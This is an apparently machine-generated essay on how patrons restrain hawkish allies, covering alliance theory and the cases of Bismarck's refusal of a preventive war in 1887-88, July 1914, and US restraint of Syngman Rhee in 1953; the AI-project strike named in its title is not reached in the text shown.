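# How patrons restrain hawkish allies from attacking, and which levers would work on a strike against an AI project

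## Why a state would hold back its own ally

An alliance is a formal agreement between states to cooperate on security, usually with a promise to help defend one another. Most explanations hold that states join alliances to deter a shared enemy, or to fight it if deterrence fails. Governments also use alliances to stop a partner from fighting. A state that has promised to defend its ally may spend a crisis pleading with it, paying it and threatening it to keep its army at home.

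*Leashes or lemmings?*, Pressman's 2002 doctoral thesis, defines alliance restraint as an "actual or anticipated diplomatic effort" by one ally to get another to give up a military policy it has proposed or end one it has begun. The definition therefore includes plans that a cabinet shelves because it expects an ally to refuse. Such plans leave few traces, so any list of known cases probably undercounts successful restraint. "Diplomatic" has to be read broadly, since governments have also used oil, loans and command arrangements to restrain allies. Merely staying out of an ally's war protects a state but does not restrain the ally.

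The state that restrains its ally is usually the patron, which the ally depends on for protection, arms or money. The hawkish ally is the partner that wants to use force when the patron does not.

Some states go further and form an alliance expressly to restrain the new ally, as Pressman argued and as the historian Paul Schroeder had argued earlier about what he called pacts of restraint. John Ikenberry, reviewing Pressman's later book, *Warring Friends* (2012), reported its finding that restraint matters as much as mutual protection as a motive for making alliances. The American treaties in East Asia support the slightly weaker claim that restraint was one motive among others. In *Powerplay*, Cha (2009) traced those treaties partly to containment of the Soviet Union and partly to a wish to control "rogue allies", anticommunist dictators who might start wars to shore up their legitimacy at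 home. The Truman and Eisenhower administrations calculated that they could control such rulers better through separate two-party treaties than through a regional pact, where committees would have diluted American influence.

### What the hawkish ally wants to do

Hawkish allies want different things, which affects how far lessons from one case apply to another. A preventive attack aims to stop a rival that is not about to attack from becoming more dangerous later. A pre-emptive attack aims to strike first when the attacker believes the rival is about to attack. Retaliation responds to an attack that has already happened. Conquest aims to take territory or overthrow a government, whatever the rival may be planning. Governments blur these distinctions in public, and often describe a preventive attack as pre-emptive because pre-emption is easier to defend in law.

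In many of the best-documented cases of restraint, the ally wanted retaliation or conquest. FPRI's *Doubling Down on Asia* (2018) recounts that Chiang Kai-shek, the ruler of Taiwan, wanted to retake mainland China and that Syngman Rhee of South Korea wanted to unify the Korean peninsula by force. South Korea in 1968 and Israel in 1991 wanted to retaliate for attacks on their own soil.

The effect of delay depends on why the ally wants to attack. A leader who wants conquest has often waited years already and can wait another. One who wants revenge may face an angry public, but the patron can offer help in the meantime, such as air defences or new weapons. A leader planning a preventive attack fears delay itself, because the rival's programme advances every month and the target gets harder to destroy. Pre-emption leaves the least time, and the patron may have only hours to dispute the ally's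 intelligence.

The lessons of retaliation and conquest therefore apply only partly to preventive attack. They apply best to an attacker's physical needs, since aircraft need the same fuel in either kind of war, and less well to persuasion.

### Entrapment and abandonment

Glenn Snyder's *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984) is the standard account of what allies fear from each other. One fear is entrapment, in which an ally pulls a state into a war it does not want. The other is abandonment, in which an ally leaves the alliance or stands aside when the state needs help. Snyder credited both terms to Michael Mandelbaum and argued that states face a dilemma between the two risks.

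The dilemma arises because reducing the risk of abandonment raises the risk of entrapment, and vice versa. If a patron promises more support to keep its ally from leaving, the ally has less reason to be careful, and the patron is more likely to be drawn into a war. If the patron instead keeps its distance and refuses to back risky policies, the ally begins to doubt that help would come. It may then look for another protector, or decide to act alone while it can. *Navigating the Twin Risks in Alliance Security Dilemma* (Peh, Park and Paik, 2026) describes the same inverse relation for a junior ally, which can look disloyal if it urges caution but makes an unwanted war more likely if it proves its loyalty.

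Patrons generally worry more about entrapment, and weaker allies about abandonment. But Peh and colleagues cite Tongfi Kim's argument that patrons dwell on entrapment largely because they have so little reason to fear abandonment, and that the weaker ally feels both fears more strongly in absolute terms. Patrons also depend on their allies. Snyder separated direct dependence, the need for an ally's help in one's own defence, from indirect dependence, the interest in keeping that ally out of an enemy's hands. The stronger partner has less direct dependence and more indirect dependence. A patron that needs to keep its ally from being conquered will find it hard to threaten credibly to let that happen.

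Studies of American alliances have found few cases of entrapment. *The Myth of Entangling Alliances* (Beckley, 2015) examined every American military conflict since 1948 and found only five in which alliance commitments even seemed to have drawn the United States in: the Taiwan Strait crises of 1954 and 1995–96, Vietnam, Bosnia and Kosovo. In each of these, the United States had other important reasons to act, or the allies also held each other back. Priebe, Rooney and colleagues (2021) reviewed the literature for the RAND Corporation in *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?* They found that scholars had identified no case of entrapment in the strict sense, meaning a war in which the United States fought to defend an ally that its own commitment had emboldened. They did find that concern for reputation, or a readiness to adopt an ally's interests, had contributed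 to American involvement in Korea, Vietnam and Libya.

Allies rarely draw their patrons into war, perhaps because patrons fear this and act to prevent it. That explanation is at least as likely as the fear being misplaced. Beckley counted seven cases in which the United States reneged on a commitment, restrained an ally from attacking a third party, or did both. The sample, as Beckley acknowledges, includes only American military conflicts, so it leaves out crises that restraint ended without American involvement in fighting.

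### The same promise heard by an enemy and an ally

A patron's promise to defend an ally influences both the ally and its opponent. Snyder wrote that a state deters an opponent by threatening to use force, and can restrain an ally by threatening not to use force on the ally's behalf. A firm, explicit commitment gives the patron leverage over the opponent, while a weak, ambiguous one gives it bargaining power over the ally. The patron wants both, but private assurances leak, so it has to send both sides the same signals.

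A firm promise can encourage an ally to take more risks, a problem called emboldenment or moral hazard. The second term comes from insurance, where a driver with full cover may take less care. The usual example is Germany's unconditional support for Austria-Hungary in July 1914, the "blank cheque", which weakened Vienna's reasons to settle its quarrel with Serbia. But if the promise is weak, the adversary may conclude that the ally stands alone and press its demands. Snyder and Paul Diesing called this tension the deterrence-versus-restraint dilemma in 1977.

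*The Deterrence-Versus-Restraint Dilemma in Extended Deterrence* (Zagare and Kilgour, 2006) models the dilemma as a game between Challenger (the adversary), Protégé (the ally) and Defender (the patron). The adversary moves first and either makes a demand of the ally or leaves things as they are. If it makes a demand, the ally concedes or holds firm. If the ally holds firm, the patron chooses whether to support it. If the patron does, the adversary backs down or goes to war. If the patron does not, the ally has to give in, and then either stays in the alliance or leaves it for another.

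Zagare and Kilgour illustrate the dilemma by assigning a value to each outcome. For the patron, peace with no demand is worth 10, the adversary backing down is worth 8, and an early concession by the ally is worth 4. If the ally gives in only after the patron has refused support, the outcome is worth 2 if the ally stays and 0 if it leaves. War is worth 1, so this patron prefers a concession by its ally to war, unless the ally would then leave.

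If the adversary is certain to fight, supporting the ally is worth 1 to the patron. Refusing is worth 2 if the ally is loyal and 0 if it would leave, so refusing has an expected value of 2(1 − *q*), where *q* is the probability that the ally would leave. Supporting the ally is the better choice when *q* is greater than one half.

The ally makes a similar calculation. Conceding early is worth 2 to it, fighting alongside the patron is worth 4, and surrendering late is worth 0 if it is loyal. If the patron gives support with probability *z*, holding firm against the same adversary is therefore worth 4*z* to a loyal ally. Such an ally is indifferent between conceding and holding firm when *z* = ½. It concedes if *z* is lower, and the patron's promise emboldens it to hold firm if *z* is higher.

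When the ally is likely to leave if the patron refuses to back it, the patron always backs it and the ally always intends to hold firm. The adversary expects this and makes no demand, so peace depends entirely on deterrence, and nothing has restrained the ally. When the ally is less likely to leave, the patron does best with a "straddle strategy", backing the ally only sometimes so that neither the ally nor the adversary can be sure of what it will do. A straddle can make a loyal ally more cautious and may deter a hesitant adversary, but it never deters an adversary that prefers war to backing down.

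Zagare and Kilgour read British policy before the First World War this way. Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, tried to deter Germany and restrain France by not committing Britain either to fight or to stay out. Sergei Sazonov, the Russian foreign minister, later wrote that an early and unambiguous declaration of solidarity might have prevented the war. Zagare and Kilgour answer that Grey could not have made such a declaration, because the cabinet was split and the public favoured neutrality until German troops entered Belgium, and that Berlin would not have believed it anyway. Historians remain divided over whether a clear stand could have averted the war. Snyder cites Luigi Albertini, who thought it could have, and A. J. P. Taylor, who disagreed.

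Timothy Crawford holds that a policy of this sort works when the states on either side have poor alternatives to turn to. Zagare and Kilgour conclude the opposite, that peace is safest when the ally can credibly threaten to realign. Given their assumptions, their logic holds for deterrence, but it supports Crawford's view when the aim is restraint, because the ally wins its patron's unconditional support by credibly threatening to leave. A hawkish ally with another protector in reserve is therefore hard to restrain.

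The game shows how protection can make an ally stubborn when an adversary makes demands. It does not include the option of the ally attacking first, so the step from stubbornness to a preventive attack is an extrapolation.

Snyder wrote that a patron tries to restrain its ally without alienating it, while deterring the opponent without provoking it. Since the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979, the United States has tried to do all this by leaving open when it would fight over Taiwan. According to The Strategist's *How allies pull the US toward nuclear conflict*, Washington had also kept its earlier commitments vague so that Taipei could not drag it into a war, but the crisis of 1958, when China shelled the islands of Quemoy and Matsu, exposed the limits of that approach. Even when a commitment is vague, leaders may feel that they have to act because they fear that standing aside will damage their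 credibility elsewhere.

### Motives other than fear of a war

Writers on restraint mention the fear of entrapment first. *The restraint effect of alliances on military responses during crises* (Hwang 2025) adds two other motives. A patron may want its ally to save its strength for the main enemy. During the Cold War, Britain and the United States were allied with Pakistan against the Communist bloc, and they tried to keep it from fighting India because such a war would have diverted its effort from that bloc. A patron may also want to preserve a regional order that suits it. Hwang's examples are the American alliances with West Germany and Japan after 1945, which kept two former great powers in check. In East Asia the motives overlapped. Cha found that American officials feared an unwanted war partly because they believed that if one small country fell to communism, its neighbours could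 follow.

Kwoun's *Friends Against Friends* examines why states sometimes publicly restrain close allies even when the target is weak and isolated and the risk of a wider war is low. Using the Suez crisis of 1956 and the Iraq crisis of 2002–03, Kwoun argues that the restraining state wants to prevent its ally from setting a precedent or sending a signal that would harm the restraining state in a separate dispute. Hwang instead attributes American opposition at Suez to a desire to avoid entrapment.

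The patron's motive affects what it has to achieve. A patron that fears only entrapment can protect itself by announcing in advance that it will not join a war its ally starts, even if the ally still attacks. A patron that cares about regional order or precedent gains from such an announcement only if the ally gives up the attack.

### The levers

A lever is any means by which a patron changes what its ally can do or wants to do. Nine levers recur in the cases.

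- A consent clause commits the ally not to use force without its partner's approval.
- Operational control, the authority to direct another state's forces in operations, puts the ally's units under a commander who answers to the patron.
- Withheld means are things the attack needs and the patron can refuse, such as fuel, landing craft, intelligence or passage through airspace.
- Money works in both directions, as aid that the patron increases in return for quiet or cuts in answer to an attack.
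- A threat to leave tells the ally that an attack will cost it the patron's protection, in the coming war or for good.
- Reassurance, through a firmer promise or troops on the ally's soil, reduces the fear that makes an attack look necessary.
- A policy substitute gives the ally another way to meet its aim, for instance a defence against the weapons it wanted to bomb.
- Messages to the adversary can ask it to stop a provocation, or let it know that the patron does not support the attack.
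- Work through the ally's own officials strengthens the ministers and generals who already oppose the attack.

Some of these levers limit what the ally can do. Consent clauses do not, despite their legal form, because a government that has signed one still has its aircraft. Other levers interfere with each other, as the deterrence-versus-restraint dilemma suggests. For example, a patron that reassures its ally weakens its own threat to leave.

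The general evidence on aid as a lever is mixed. Peh and colleagues study diplomacy, but two other works study aid. Priebe and colleagues found that the United States had used military and economic aid to try to keep partners from starting conflicts, sometimes successfully and sometimes not. Miller (2026), in *Does the Security Assistance the US Provides Really Work?*, reads the research as showing that military aid influences partners best when it comes with conditions. Miller says Washington is reluctant to set them because it fears that the partner will turn to China, Russia or Iran, and the partner knows this.

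A weaker ally has fewer levers for restraining a stronger one, because it can hardly threaten to leave a partner it depends on for survival. Peh and colleagues studied South Korea during three crises between the United States and North Korea, in 1993–94, 2002–05 and 2017–18, and identified three methods that remain: consultation inside the alliance, appeals to other governments and international bodies, and direct offers to the adversary. Australia, Canada and New Zealand similarly used sustained diplomacy in 1954–55 to press the United States to make Chiang's forces withdraw from disputed islands off the Chinese coast.

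A patron that has a lever may still fail to restrain its ally. Pressman attributes successful restraint to a combination of capabilities, interests and communication. Hwang finds that weaker states with a major-power ally are less likely to respond to a crisis with force. Brookings' *Why the United States struggles to end partners' wars* reports that American leverage over a partner tends to decline after the first stages of a war, so a patron has reason to state its terms before the fighting starts.

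## Bismarck and Austria-Hungary: a defensive treaty used to refuse a preventive war

Paul Schroeder's 1976 essay *Alliances, 1815–1945*, reprinted in 2004, draws on European diplomatic history to argue that governments used alliances to control their partners, not only to add one army to another. In Schroeder's view, an alliance gave each member some influence over the other's policy, and governments often signed mainly to gain that influence. Germany's treaty with Austria-Hungary is one of the best-documented examples.

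Schroeder also called these pacts of restraint *pacta de contrahendo*. Lawyers use the Latin phrase for an agreement to conclude a later agreement, so the English name is clearer.

Such motives are hard to prove from a treaty's text, since governments do not state there that they distrust their partner. The evidence is better for the winter of 1887–88, when generals in Berlin were pressing for an attack on Russia and ministers in Vienna kept minutes of what they thought the treaty would let them do.

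### What the treaty promised

Germany and Austria-Hungary signed their treaty, the Dual Alliance, on 7 October 1879. Its first article, reproduced in *Dual Alliance, 7 October 1879*, required each to give the other full support should "one of the two Empires be attacked by Russia". If another power, such as France, attacked, the ally owed only benevolent neutrality, unless Russia joined the attack. Neither ally had to help in a war that the other had started.

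Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, later made a second treaty, with Austria-Hungary's likely enemy, Russia. In the secret Reinsurance Treaty of June 1887, Germany and Russia each promised benevolent neutrality if the other went to war. German History in Documents and Images' *Secret Reinsurance Treaty with Russia (June 18, 1887)* lists two exceptions: an unprovoked German attack on France and an unprovoked Russian attack on Austria-Hungary.

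Bismarck explained the combined effect of Germany's commitments in a letter to Emperor Wilhelm I. Germany would help Austria-Hungary if Russia attacked it, and would stay neutral if Austria-Hungary attacked Russia. Both empires therefore had a strong reason to keep the peace. If they fought anyway, Wilhelm would decide which of them was the attacker. The letter is printed in *Die Große Politik der Europäischen Kabinette 1871-1914* (Lepsius, Mendelssohn Bartholdy and Thimme, 1922), a collection of documents commissioned by the German foreign ministry.

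A defensive promise eases the dilemma between deterrence and restraint, because a patron can use the same clause to warn the adversary and to deny protection to a hawkish ally that attacks first. But someone has to decide who attacked, and Bismarck intended the German government to make that decision.

Patricia Weitsman's *Dangerous Alliances* (2004) describes a related use of treaties that she calls tethering, where states that pose a moderate threat to each other ally to keep their rival close and manage the quarrel. The Three Emperors' League, which bound Germany, Austria-Hungary and Russia together until it lapsed in 1887, is an example. Bismarck defended the Reinsurance Treaty on similar grounds, telling Wilhelm that without any treaty Germany would lose all control over the course of Russian policy. The Dual Alliance served a different purpose, because Austria-Hungary hardly threatened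 Germany by 1879 and Bismarck had to manage its quarrel with Russia instead.

### The generals' case for striking first

That quarrel became dangerous in the summer of 1887, when the Bulgarians elected Ferdinand of Coburg as their prince against Russia's wishes. Russia blamed Austria-Hungary for this diplomatic defeat, as Palotás (1991) recounts in *Ausztria–Magyarország és a háborús válság 1887/88-ban*. In November Russia moved a cavalry division from the interior towards Lublin, near the Austrian frontier, which alarmed staff officers in Berlin and Vienna.

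The German General Staff pressed hardest for a preventive attack. On 30 November its chief, Helmuth von Moltke, gave Bismarck a memorandum concluding that Russia was arming for immediate war. According to Fuller (1922), in *Bismarck's Diplomacy at Its Zenith*, the memorandum as a whole tended to recommend attacking first. Moltke's deputy, Alfred von Waldersee, discussed a Russian war with the Austrian ambassador, and the German military attaché in Vienna, Major von Deines, urged the Austrians on until Berlin sharply rebuked him.

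The soldiers in Vienna were more cautious. Emperor Franz Joseph called a military council on 8 December, and its minutes, *Kommissionelle Beratung, Wien, 8. Dezember 1887*, record no proposal for an immediate attack. Friedrich von Beck, the chief of the general staff, estimated that even after reinforcement Austria-Hungary would have about 33,000 men in Galicia, its exposed north-eastern province, against about 90,000 Russians across the border. Beck and Archduke Albrecht, the army's inspector-general, both wanted to avoid fighting until winter was over, and Albrecht reminded the council what cold had done to the armies of 1812.

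Beck proposed that if Russia moved more divisions into Poland, he would meet Moltke and Waldersee to make a binding agreement that declared the case for war had arisen, outlined a joint plan and set the date of the first operations. Such an agreement would have let the soldiers decide when the treaty applied. Their plans already blurred the distinction between attacker and victim. At a ministers' meeting recorded in *Gemeinsamer Ministerrat, Wien, 19. Dezember 1887*, Franz Joseph said that the planners of both armies had always meant to begin any necessary war with Russia by attacking, with the Germans moving first if possible.

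### How Bismarck refused

Bismarck declined to say in advance what Germany would do in doubtful cases. Early in December Franz Joseph asked what Germany would do if war with Russia broke out and it was unclear whether the treaty obliged Germany to help. Bismarck noted on the report that he could not answer without, in Fuller's translation, "encouraging Austria to bring on a war at our expense". Gustav Kálnoky, the Austro-Hungarian foreign minister, understood this and told the council of 8 December that Berlin was withholding assurances because it feared they would make Vienna act more rashly in the Balkans.

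Bismarck made his refusal explicit on 15 December, when he wrote to his ambassador in Vienna that he would never agree to a "prophylactic attack" on Russia. If Austria-Hungary brought on the war, Germany would stay out of it and attack France instead. He did not object in principle to striking first. In an 1871 speech reproduced in *The War Scare of 1875*, he had called defence through offence common and usually effective. But he saw nothing for Germany to gain from a war with Russia. In May 1887 he had written that there were no objects of dispute between the two countries and that the real danger lay with France.

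Austrian staff officers kept seeking further German commitments into January 1888. They asked Germany to hold a covering force on its eastern frontier even in a war the treaty did not cover, and then to promise to declare war at the same time as Austria-Hungary in a loosely defined case of common action. Bismarck conceded only that obvious Russian preparations to attack Galicia would justify German mobilisation. Kálnoky's last attempt to get more failed on 19 January.

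The ministers had already discussed the consequences of Berlin's refusal on 5 January. The minutes of that meeting, *Gemeinsamer Ministerrat, Wien, 5. Januar 1888*, record what came closest to a civilian plea for preventive war. Kálmán Tisza, the Hungarian prime minister, expected Russia to arm until it was ready and then choose when to attack. He regretted that Berlin had not adopted the idea of striking first. Julian Dunajewski, the Austrian finance minister, added that years of alarm would exhaust Germany and Austria-Hungary sooner than Russia, because they would do more economic damage in more developed countries.

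Kálnoky answered with the arguments he had heard from Berlin. Germany had only just passed its new reserve law, Austria-Hungary was halfway through changing its rifles, and money troubles or unrest at home might cripple Russia while they waited. The war minister, Arthur von Bylandt-Rheidt, judged that waiting gave everyone roughly equal chances. Most of these points were reasons to doubt Tisza's forecast that delay favoured Russia.

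Tisza then gave the clearest evidence that the refusal worked. He said it would be too dangerous for Austria-Hungary to drag Germany into the war by acting alone, and that if Germany did not want a decision, they could only wait and stay watchful. Eduard Taaffe, the Austrian prime minister, agreed that no war could begin without a prior understanding with Berlin.

Russia's retreat over Bulgaria also eased the crisis. On 18 December its ambassador had assured Kálnoky that Russia had no intention of going to war. Winter and the state of the army had ruled out an early attack in any case. But in January the ministers were discussing the following summer, when neither winter nor the immediate quarrel would have stopped them. They still treated German consent as indispensable.

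They did so even though they suspected that Germany would have to rescue them. In December Kálnoky had told the council that if Russia beat the Austrian army, Germany could expect a Russian and French attack, so it would join the war to protect itself. Bismarck had given them reason to think so in 1876, when he told Russia that Germany could tolerate either neighbour losing a battle but could not let either be mortally wounded. His threat to stay out was therefore only partly credible, but it restrained Vienna because, in a war with Russia, Vienna could not risk being wrong about when German help would arrive.

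The fear of looking like the attacker also affected what the army did. Beck warned against troop movements that might make Austria-Hungary seem the aggressor, and Franz Joseph judged the proposals by that risk. He approved the early transfer of engineers and fortress gunners to Galicia, which he did not consider provocative. Beck also wanted to send an infantry division from the Vienna area, but Franz Joseph allowed only preparations for the move.

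### Whether Bismarck wanted peace or only neutrality

Bismarck was less consistent that winter than his refusals suggest. He urged Vienna to prepare militarily, complained when it would not spend the money, and on 9 December sent it Moltke's memorandum, though he disagreed with its conclusions. He wrote later that he had only wanted "to warm the Austrian army command at the fire of ours". He also wrote that if he were the Austrian minister and were sure of active British, Italian and Turkish help, he might risk war himself.

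Fuller concludes that these dispatches amounted to strong encouragement to fight Russia, provided that nobody counted on German help. Palotás likewise thinks Bismarck would have preferred Britain and Austria-Hungary to fight Russia while Germany stayed neutral and free to deal with France. In the same dispatch of 15 December, however, Bismarck stressed that Germany must not encourage any Austrian aggression. He also had a domestic reason to raise alarm about Russia, because he needed the Reichstag to pass an army bill.

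There is strong evidence that Bismarck refused to let Germany join a preventive war, but weaker evidence on whether he would have tried to stop others from fighting one. The difference did not matter in practice, because Britain did not want to join a provoked war against Russia and Austria-Hungary would not fight without Germany.

### Why he published the treaty

In May 1887, Bismarck first proposed publishing the treaty. While the text was secret, Russians could imagine either that it supported conquest or that it meant little. Count Shuvalov, the Russian ambassador in Berlin, underestimated it, so Bismarck showed him the main articles to make clear that Germany had to help Austria-Hungary with full force from the start.

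Newspapers in Austria-Hungary made the opposite mistake of assuming that Germany had put its policy at Vienna's disposal. They accused Germany of disloyalty whenever it declined to back a purely Austrian interest.

The matter became urgent on 11 January 1888, when deputies in Budapest asked their government whether the nation could rely on the German and Italian alliances in a war with Russia. Bismarck told Vienna that he would have to explain the treaty's true scope in the Reichstag, and that the less Vienna did to correct the Hungarian newspapers, the more fully he would explain it. Kálnoky agreed to publish the treaty, though he preferred to do so in the two official gazettes rather than in the Hungarian parliament. He predicted that people would assume there were other, secret articles. The text appeared on 3 February, and three days later Bismarck spoke at length in the Reichstag against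 striking first.

Publishing the treaty took away the hawks' best argument, that Germany was already committed. It also made the treaty harder for Bismarck himself to evade later, but he had considered that. In his instruction of 22 January (in Lepsius and colleagues), he argued that a public familiar with the treaty would more easily see that whoever fires the first shot is not always the attacker. He wanted to limit his ally publicly while keeping enough room to call a German offensive defensive if he ever needed to.

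### The same treaty in 1912–13 and in July 1914

The limit weakened after Bismarck fell from office in March 1890. His successors let the Reinsurance Treaty lapse that year. *Terminating the Reinsurance Treaty with Russia (1890)*, from German History in Documents and Images, contains a German official's argument that Germany might refuse Austria-Hungary at the start of a Balkan crisis but would have to fight for its ally once the crisis escalated. In January 1909 the younger Helmuth von Moltke, now chief of the General Staff, went further by writing to his Austrian counterpart, Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, that if Austria-Hungary invaded Serbia and Russia mobilised in response, Germany would mobilise too. Bismarck had refused to interpret the treaty with Austria-Hungary this way, and its wording had not changed since.

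German leaders still held Vienna back during the Balkan wars of 1912 and 1913. When Serbian troops reached the Adriatic in November 1912, Emperor Wilhelm II at first saw no reason to risk a European war over Albanian ports. In February 1913 the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, urged Vienna not to use force while relations with Britain were improving. In July Berlin again opposed an attack on Serbia.

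This restraint was already conditional. In December 1912 Bethmann Hollweg publicly promised to stand by Austria-Hungary if a third power attacked it. *The War Council (December 1912)*, in German History in Documents and Images, records that Wilhelm met his military chiefs six days later and talked of finding Balkan allies for Austria-Hungary so that Germany could use its full strength against France. In October 1913 Vienna issued an ultimatum ordering Serbia to leave Albania, Berlin supported it, and Serbia complied. Vienna could conclude from this that threats worked when Germany supported them.

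After a Bosnian Serb killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo, Vienna asked what Germany would do. On 5 July 1914 Wilhelm promised full support even if an attack on Serbia led to war with Russia, and Bethmann Hollweg confirmed it the next day. Both wanted Vienna to act quickly. Kálmán Tisza had cited German reluctance in 1888 as the reason to wait, but when his son István, the Hungarian prime minister in 1914, opposed the attack for another week, colleagues who wanted war used the German promise against him.

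Berlin tried to slow its ally at the end of July 1914, after Austria-Hungary had declared war on Serbia. Wilhelm suggested that the army halt in Belgrade, and on 30 July Bethmann Hollweg pressed Vienna to accept mediation. The same day Moltke urged Conrad to mobilise against Russia. Bismarck had faced similar contact between the two armies in 1887 and had silenced the attaché responsible. Bethmann Hollweg did not control his generals, and Germany had already spent three weeks telling Vienna to go to war.

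The Dual Alliance did not require any of this, since Austria-Hungary was the attacker. Italy, bound to both empires by another defensive treaty, stayed neutral on the same grounds. So the explanation must lie in Berlin's calculations.

Germany's fear of losing its ally had grown. In 1887 Germany had a treaty with Russia and could expect Austria-Hungary to accept a refusal. By 1914 Russia was allied with France, few Germans trusted Italy, and Austria-Hungary was the only great power on which Germany could rely. Snyder's account of alliances predicts that a patron in this position will promise more. But Germany was just as dependent in 1912 and early 1913, when it still refused, so dependence alone cannot explain the timing of the change.

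Germany's military outlook was also worse. Russia was expanding its army and its western railways, and German planners expected to lose their advantage within about three years. In the spring of 1914, according to Mental Floss' *Moltke Calls for War Without Delay*, Moltke pressed Gottlieb von Jagow, who ran the foreign ministry, to accept a preventive war while Germany could still win one. Moltke's uncle had made much the same case to Bismarck in 1887, and Bismarck had rejected it. In 1914, however, the civilian leaders were willing to accept a war with Russia if it came. They had moved closer to the generals' view, probably out of fear both for Austria-Hungary and for the future.

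Historians disagree about how far they had moved. Sidney Fay's *The Origins of the World War* (1928) argued that Germany had not planned the war and was a victim of its Austrian alliance and its own folly. Fritz Fischer's *Griff nach der Weltmacht* (1961) argued that German leaders urged Vienna on and willingly risked a European war to win a dominant position, and his later work treated the war council of December 1912 as evidence that they had intended war. Konrad Jarausch (1969) described Bethmann Hollweg's policy as a calculated risk, in which he hoped for a local victory over Serbia but accepted a continental war if Russia intervened. Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) spreads responsibility across the capitals and gives more weight to decisions made in Vienna, Belgrade, St Petersburg and Paris.

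On Jarausch's reading, July 1914 was mostly a case of a patron choosing not to restrain its ally, and Berlin intended to embolden Vienna, at least against Serbia. This explains why Berlin urged speed in the first week of July, when it had a clear chance to refuse, which fits badly with the idea that Vienna simply dragged Germany in. It also accounts for the late attempts to have Austria-Hungary halt in Belgrade, which are hard to square with a long-prepared plan for European war.

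## South Korea: holding back Rhee in 1953 and Park in 1968

Bismarck restrained Austria-Hungary mainly by refusing to fight beside it. The United States had more ways to restrain South Korea. It paid for over half of the country's military spending in the 1950s, an American general commanded the South Korean army, and American troops held part of the front line. Washington used all of this to keep Syngman Rhee from attacking the North around the time of the 1953 armistice, and to keep Park Chung Hee from attacking it after North Korean commandos tried to kill him in 1968. Declassified telegrams document both efforts closely, though mostly from the American side.

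### What Washington gave and took in 1953

By the spring of 1953 the Korean War was a stalemate, and the UN Command, the American-led force defending the South, was negotiating a truce. Rhee wanted to fight on until he had united Korea. When full talks resumed on 26 April, South Korea was openly threatening to continue the war alone, according to Korean War Online.

American commanders had a contingency plan, called Everready, in case Rhee turned against the UN Command. The State Department's *Scope of the Coverage*, an introduction to its published documents, notes that Washington decided to negotiate with Rhee rather than try to replace him. It offered him a defence treaty, economic aid and support for his armed forces. According to a telegram in the State Department (1953) files, he had all of these offers by mid-June and still refused to cooperate on any terms. On 18 June South Korean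 guards followed his orders, although their army was under American command, and freed about 27,000 North Korean prisoners of war, whose fate the negotiators had just settled.

Eisenhower sent Walter Robertson, an assistant secretary of state, to Seoul. Rhee asked for an army of about 20 divisions, aid, an immediate guarantee of a treaty, and a 90-day limit on the political conference after the truce. Robertson (1953), in *The Assistant Secretary of State for Far Eastern Affairs (Robertson)*, reported the written answer of 27 June. The United States would provide the aid, support the 20 divisions and begin negotiating the treaty. In return, Rhee had to support the armistice and leave his forces under the UN commander's operational control until both governments agreed that this was no longer necessary, which gave Washington a veto over any change.

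Rhee also wanted a promise that the United States would resume the war if the conference failed to unify Korea. Robertson replied on 2 July that Eisenhower could not legally make one, because only Congress could declare war. The United States could offer only to walk out of a fruitless conference with South Korea and then consult. A week later Rhee wrote that he would not obstruct the truce, and it was signed on 27 July.

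### The promise Rhee would not make

In August Rhee agreed with John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, to keep his forces under the UN Command only until the treaty came into force, which both expected early in 1954. By autumn Rhee was saying he would order an attack once that period ended. Dulles warned in his *Memorandum by the Secretary of State to the President* that if Vice President Richard Nixon merely listened to such talk on a coming visit, Rhee would probably believe that Washington secretly supported him.

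Nixon therefore carried a letter from Eisenhower, which is in the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Vice President*. Eisenhower wrote that if he thought Rhee might restart the war, he could not recommend the treaty to the Senate or ask Congress for aid that would "merely create new targets". He also warned that if Rhee attacked alone, he would plan how to keep American and other UN forces out of it, and the South Korean army might never recover from the defeat.

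The National Security Council had approved blunter language for use in Seoul. According to Lay's *U.S. Courses of Action in Korea*, officials were to tell Rhee and other South Korean leaders that the UN Command would not support an attack, the United States would supply nothing for it, and all economic aid would stop immediately.

Rhee read Eisenhower's letter aloud, called it "a very fine letter" and promised to inform Eisenhower before taking any action alone. Nixon explained that Washington needed an agreement to act together, but he did not get one, according to his *Draft Telegram From the Vice President to the Secretary of State* (1953).

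Bowie (1953), the State Department's head of policy planning, assessed this promise in *Memorandum by the Director of the Policy Planning Staff (Bowie)*. He argued that Rhee would very probably not attack as long as he believed the United States was both determined and able to stay out of a war he started. If Rhee came to doubt either, an attack was "highly possible". Bowie advised against demanding a written promise, because Rhee had committed himself too publicly to back down. He recommended that Eisenhower instead write back as though Rhee had already given a satisfactory assurance, since Rhee would find that hard to deny without starting a quarrel.

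Eisenhower took this advice. In *President Eisenhower to the President of the Republic of Korea (Rhee)* (1954), he wrote that Nixon was satisfied Rhee would not restart the war alone, and that Eisenhower would ask Congress to go ahead "in reliance on this". Rhee had promised only to give notice, so American officials had in effect written the consent clause themselves.

Bowie did not expect the letter to be enough. He also wanted to redeploy American troops so they could stay out of a South Korean offensive, and to make American intentions clear to other leaders in Seoul. In November 1954 the two governments initialled an Agreed Minute that kept South Korean forces under the UN Command while the Command was responsible for the country's defence. The State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1952–1954, Korea, Volume XV, Part 2* puts the accompanying American programmes at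 up to $700 million for the fiscal year. American policy the following year, set out in the State Department's *Note by the Executive Secretary*, went beyond cutting off supplies. If South Korea attacked, the UN Command would block the offensive where feasible and tell the Communists that it was not involved.

Rhee never attacked. He may have been bluffing for better terms, and he told Nixon that Korea could not possibly act alone. The release of the prisoners suggests his soldiers might have followed him across the line regardless of the formal chain of command. But he could not have supplied them there for long, and he knew the Americans would not supply them either.

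### Cha's "powerplay" argument

Cha calls the strategy behind the East Asian treaties "powerplay," which means building a deliberately unequal alliance to gain as much control as possible over the smaller ally. The United States signed separate treaties with Japan in 1951, South Korea in 1953 and Taiwan in 1954. Writers call the result a hub-and-spokes system because each ally had a treaty with Washington but none with the other allies.

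The main objection is that Washington kept trying to build a regional alliance. Izumikawa (2020) finds that these efforts lasted until the early 1960s, well after the United States had signed the separate treaties. Australia and Britain had objected to an earlier proposal for a Pacific pact, in 1950–51, and Japan had been reluctant. Cha calls that proposal "window dressing", but the later efforts are harder to dismiss. The Korean treaty itself describes the arrangement as pending a more comprehensive system of regional security.

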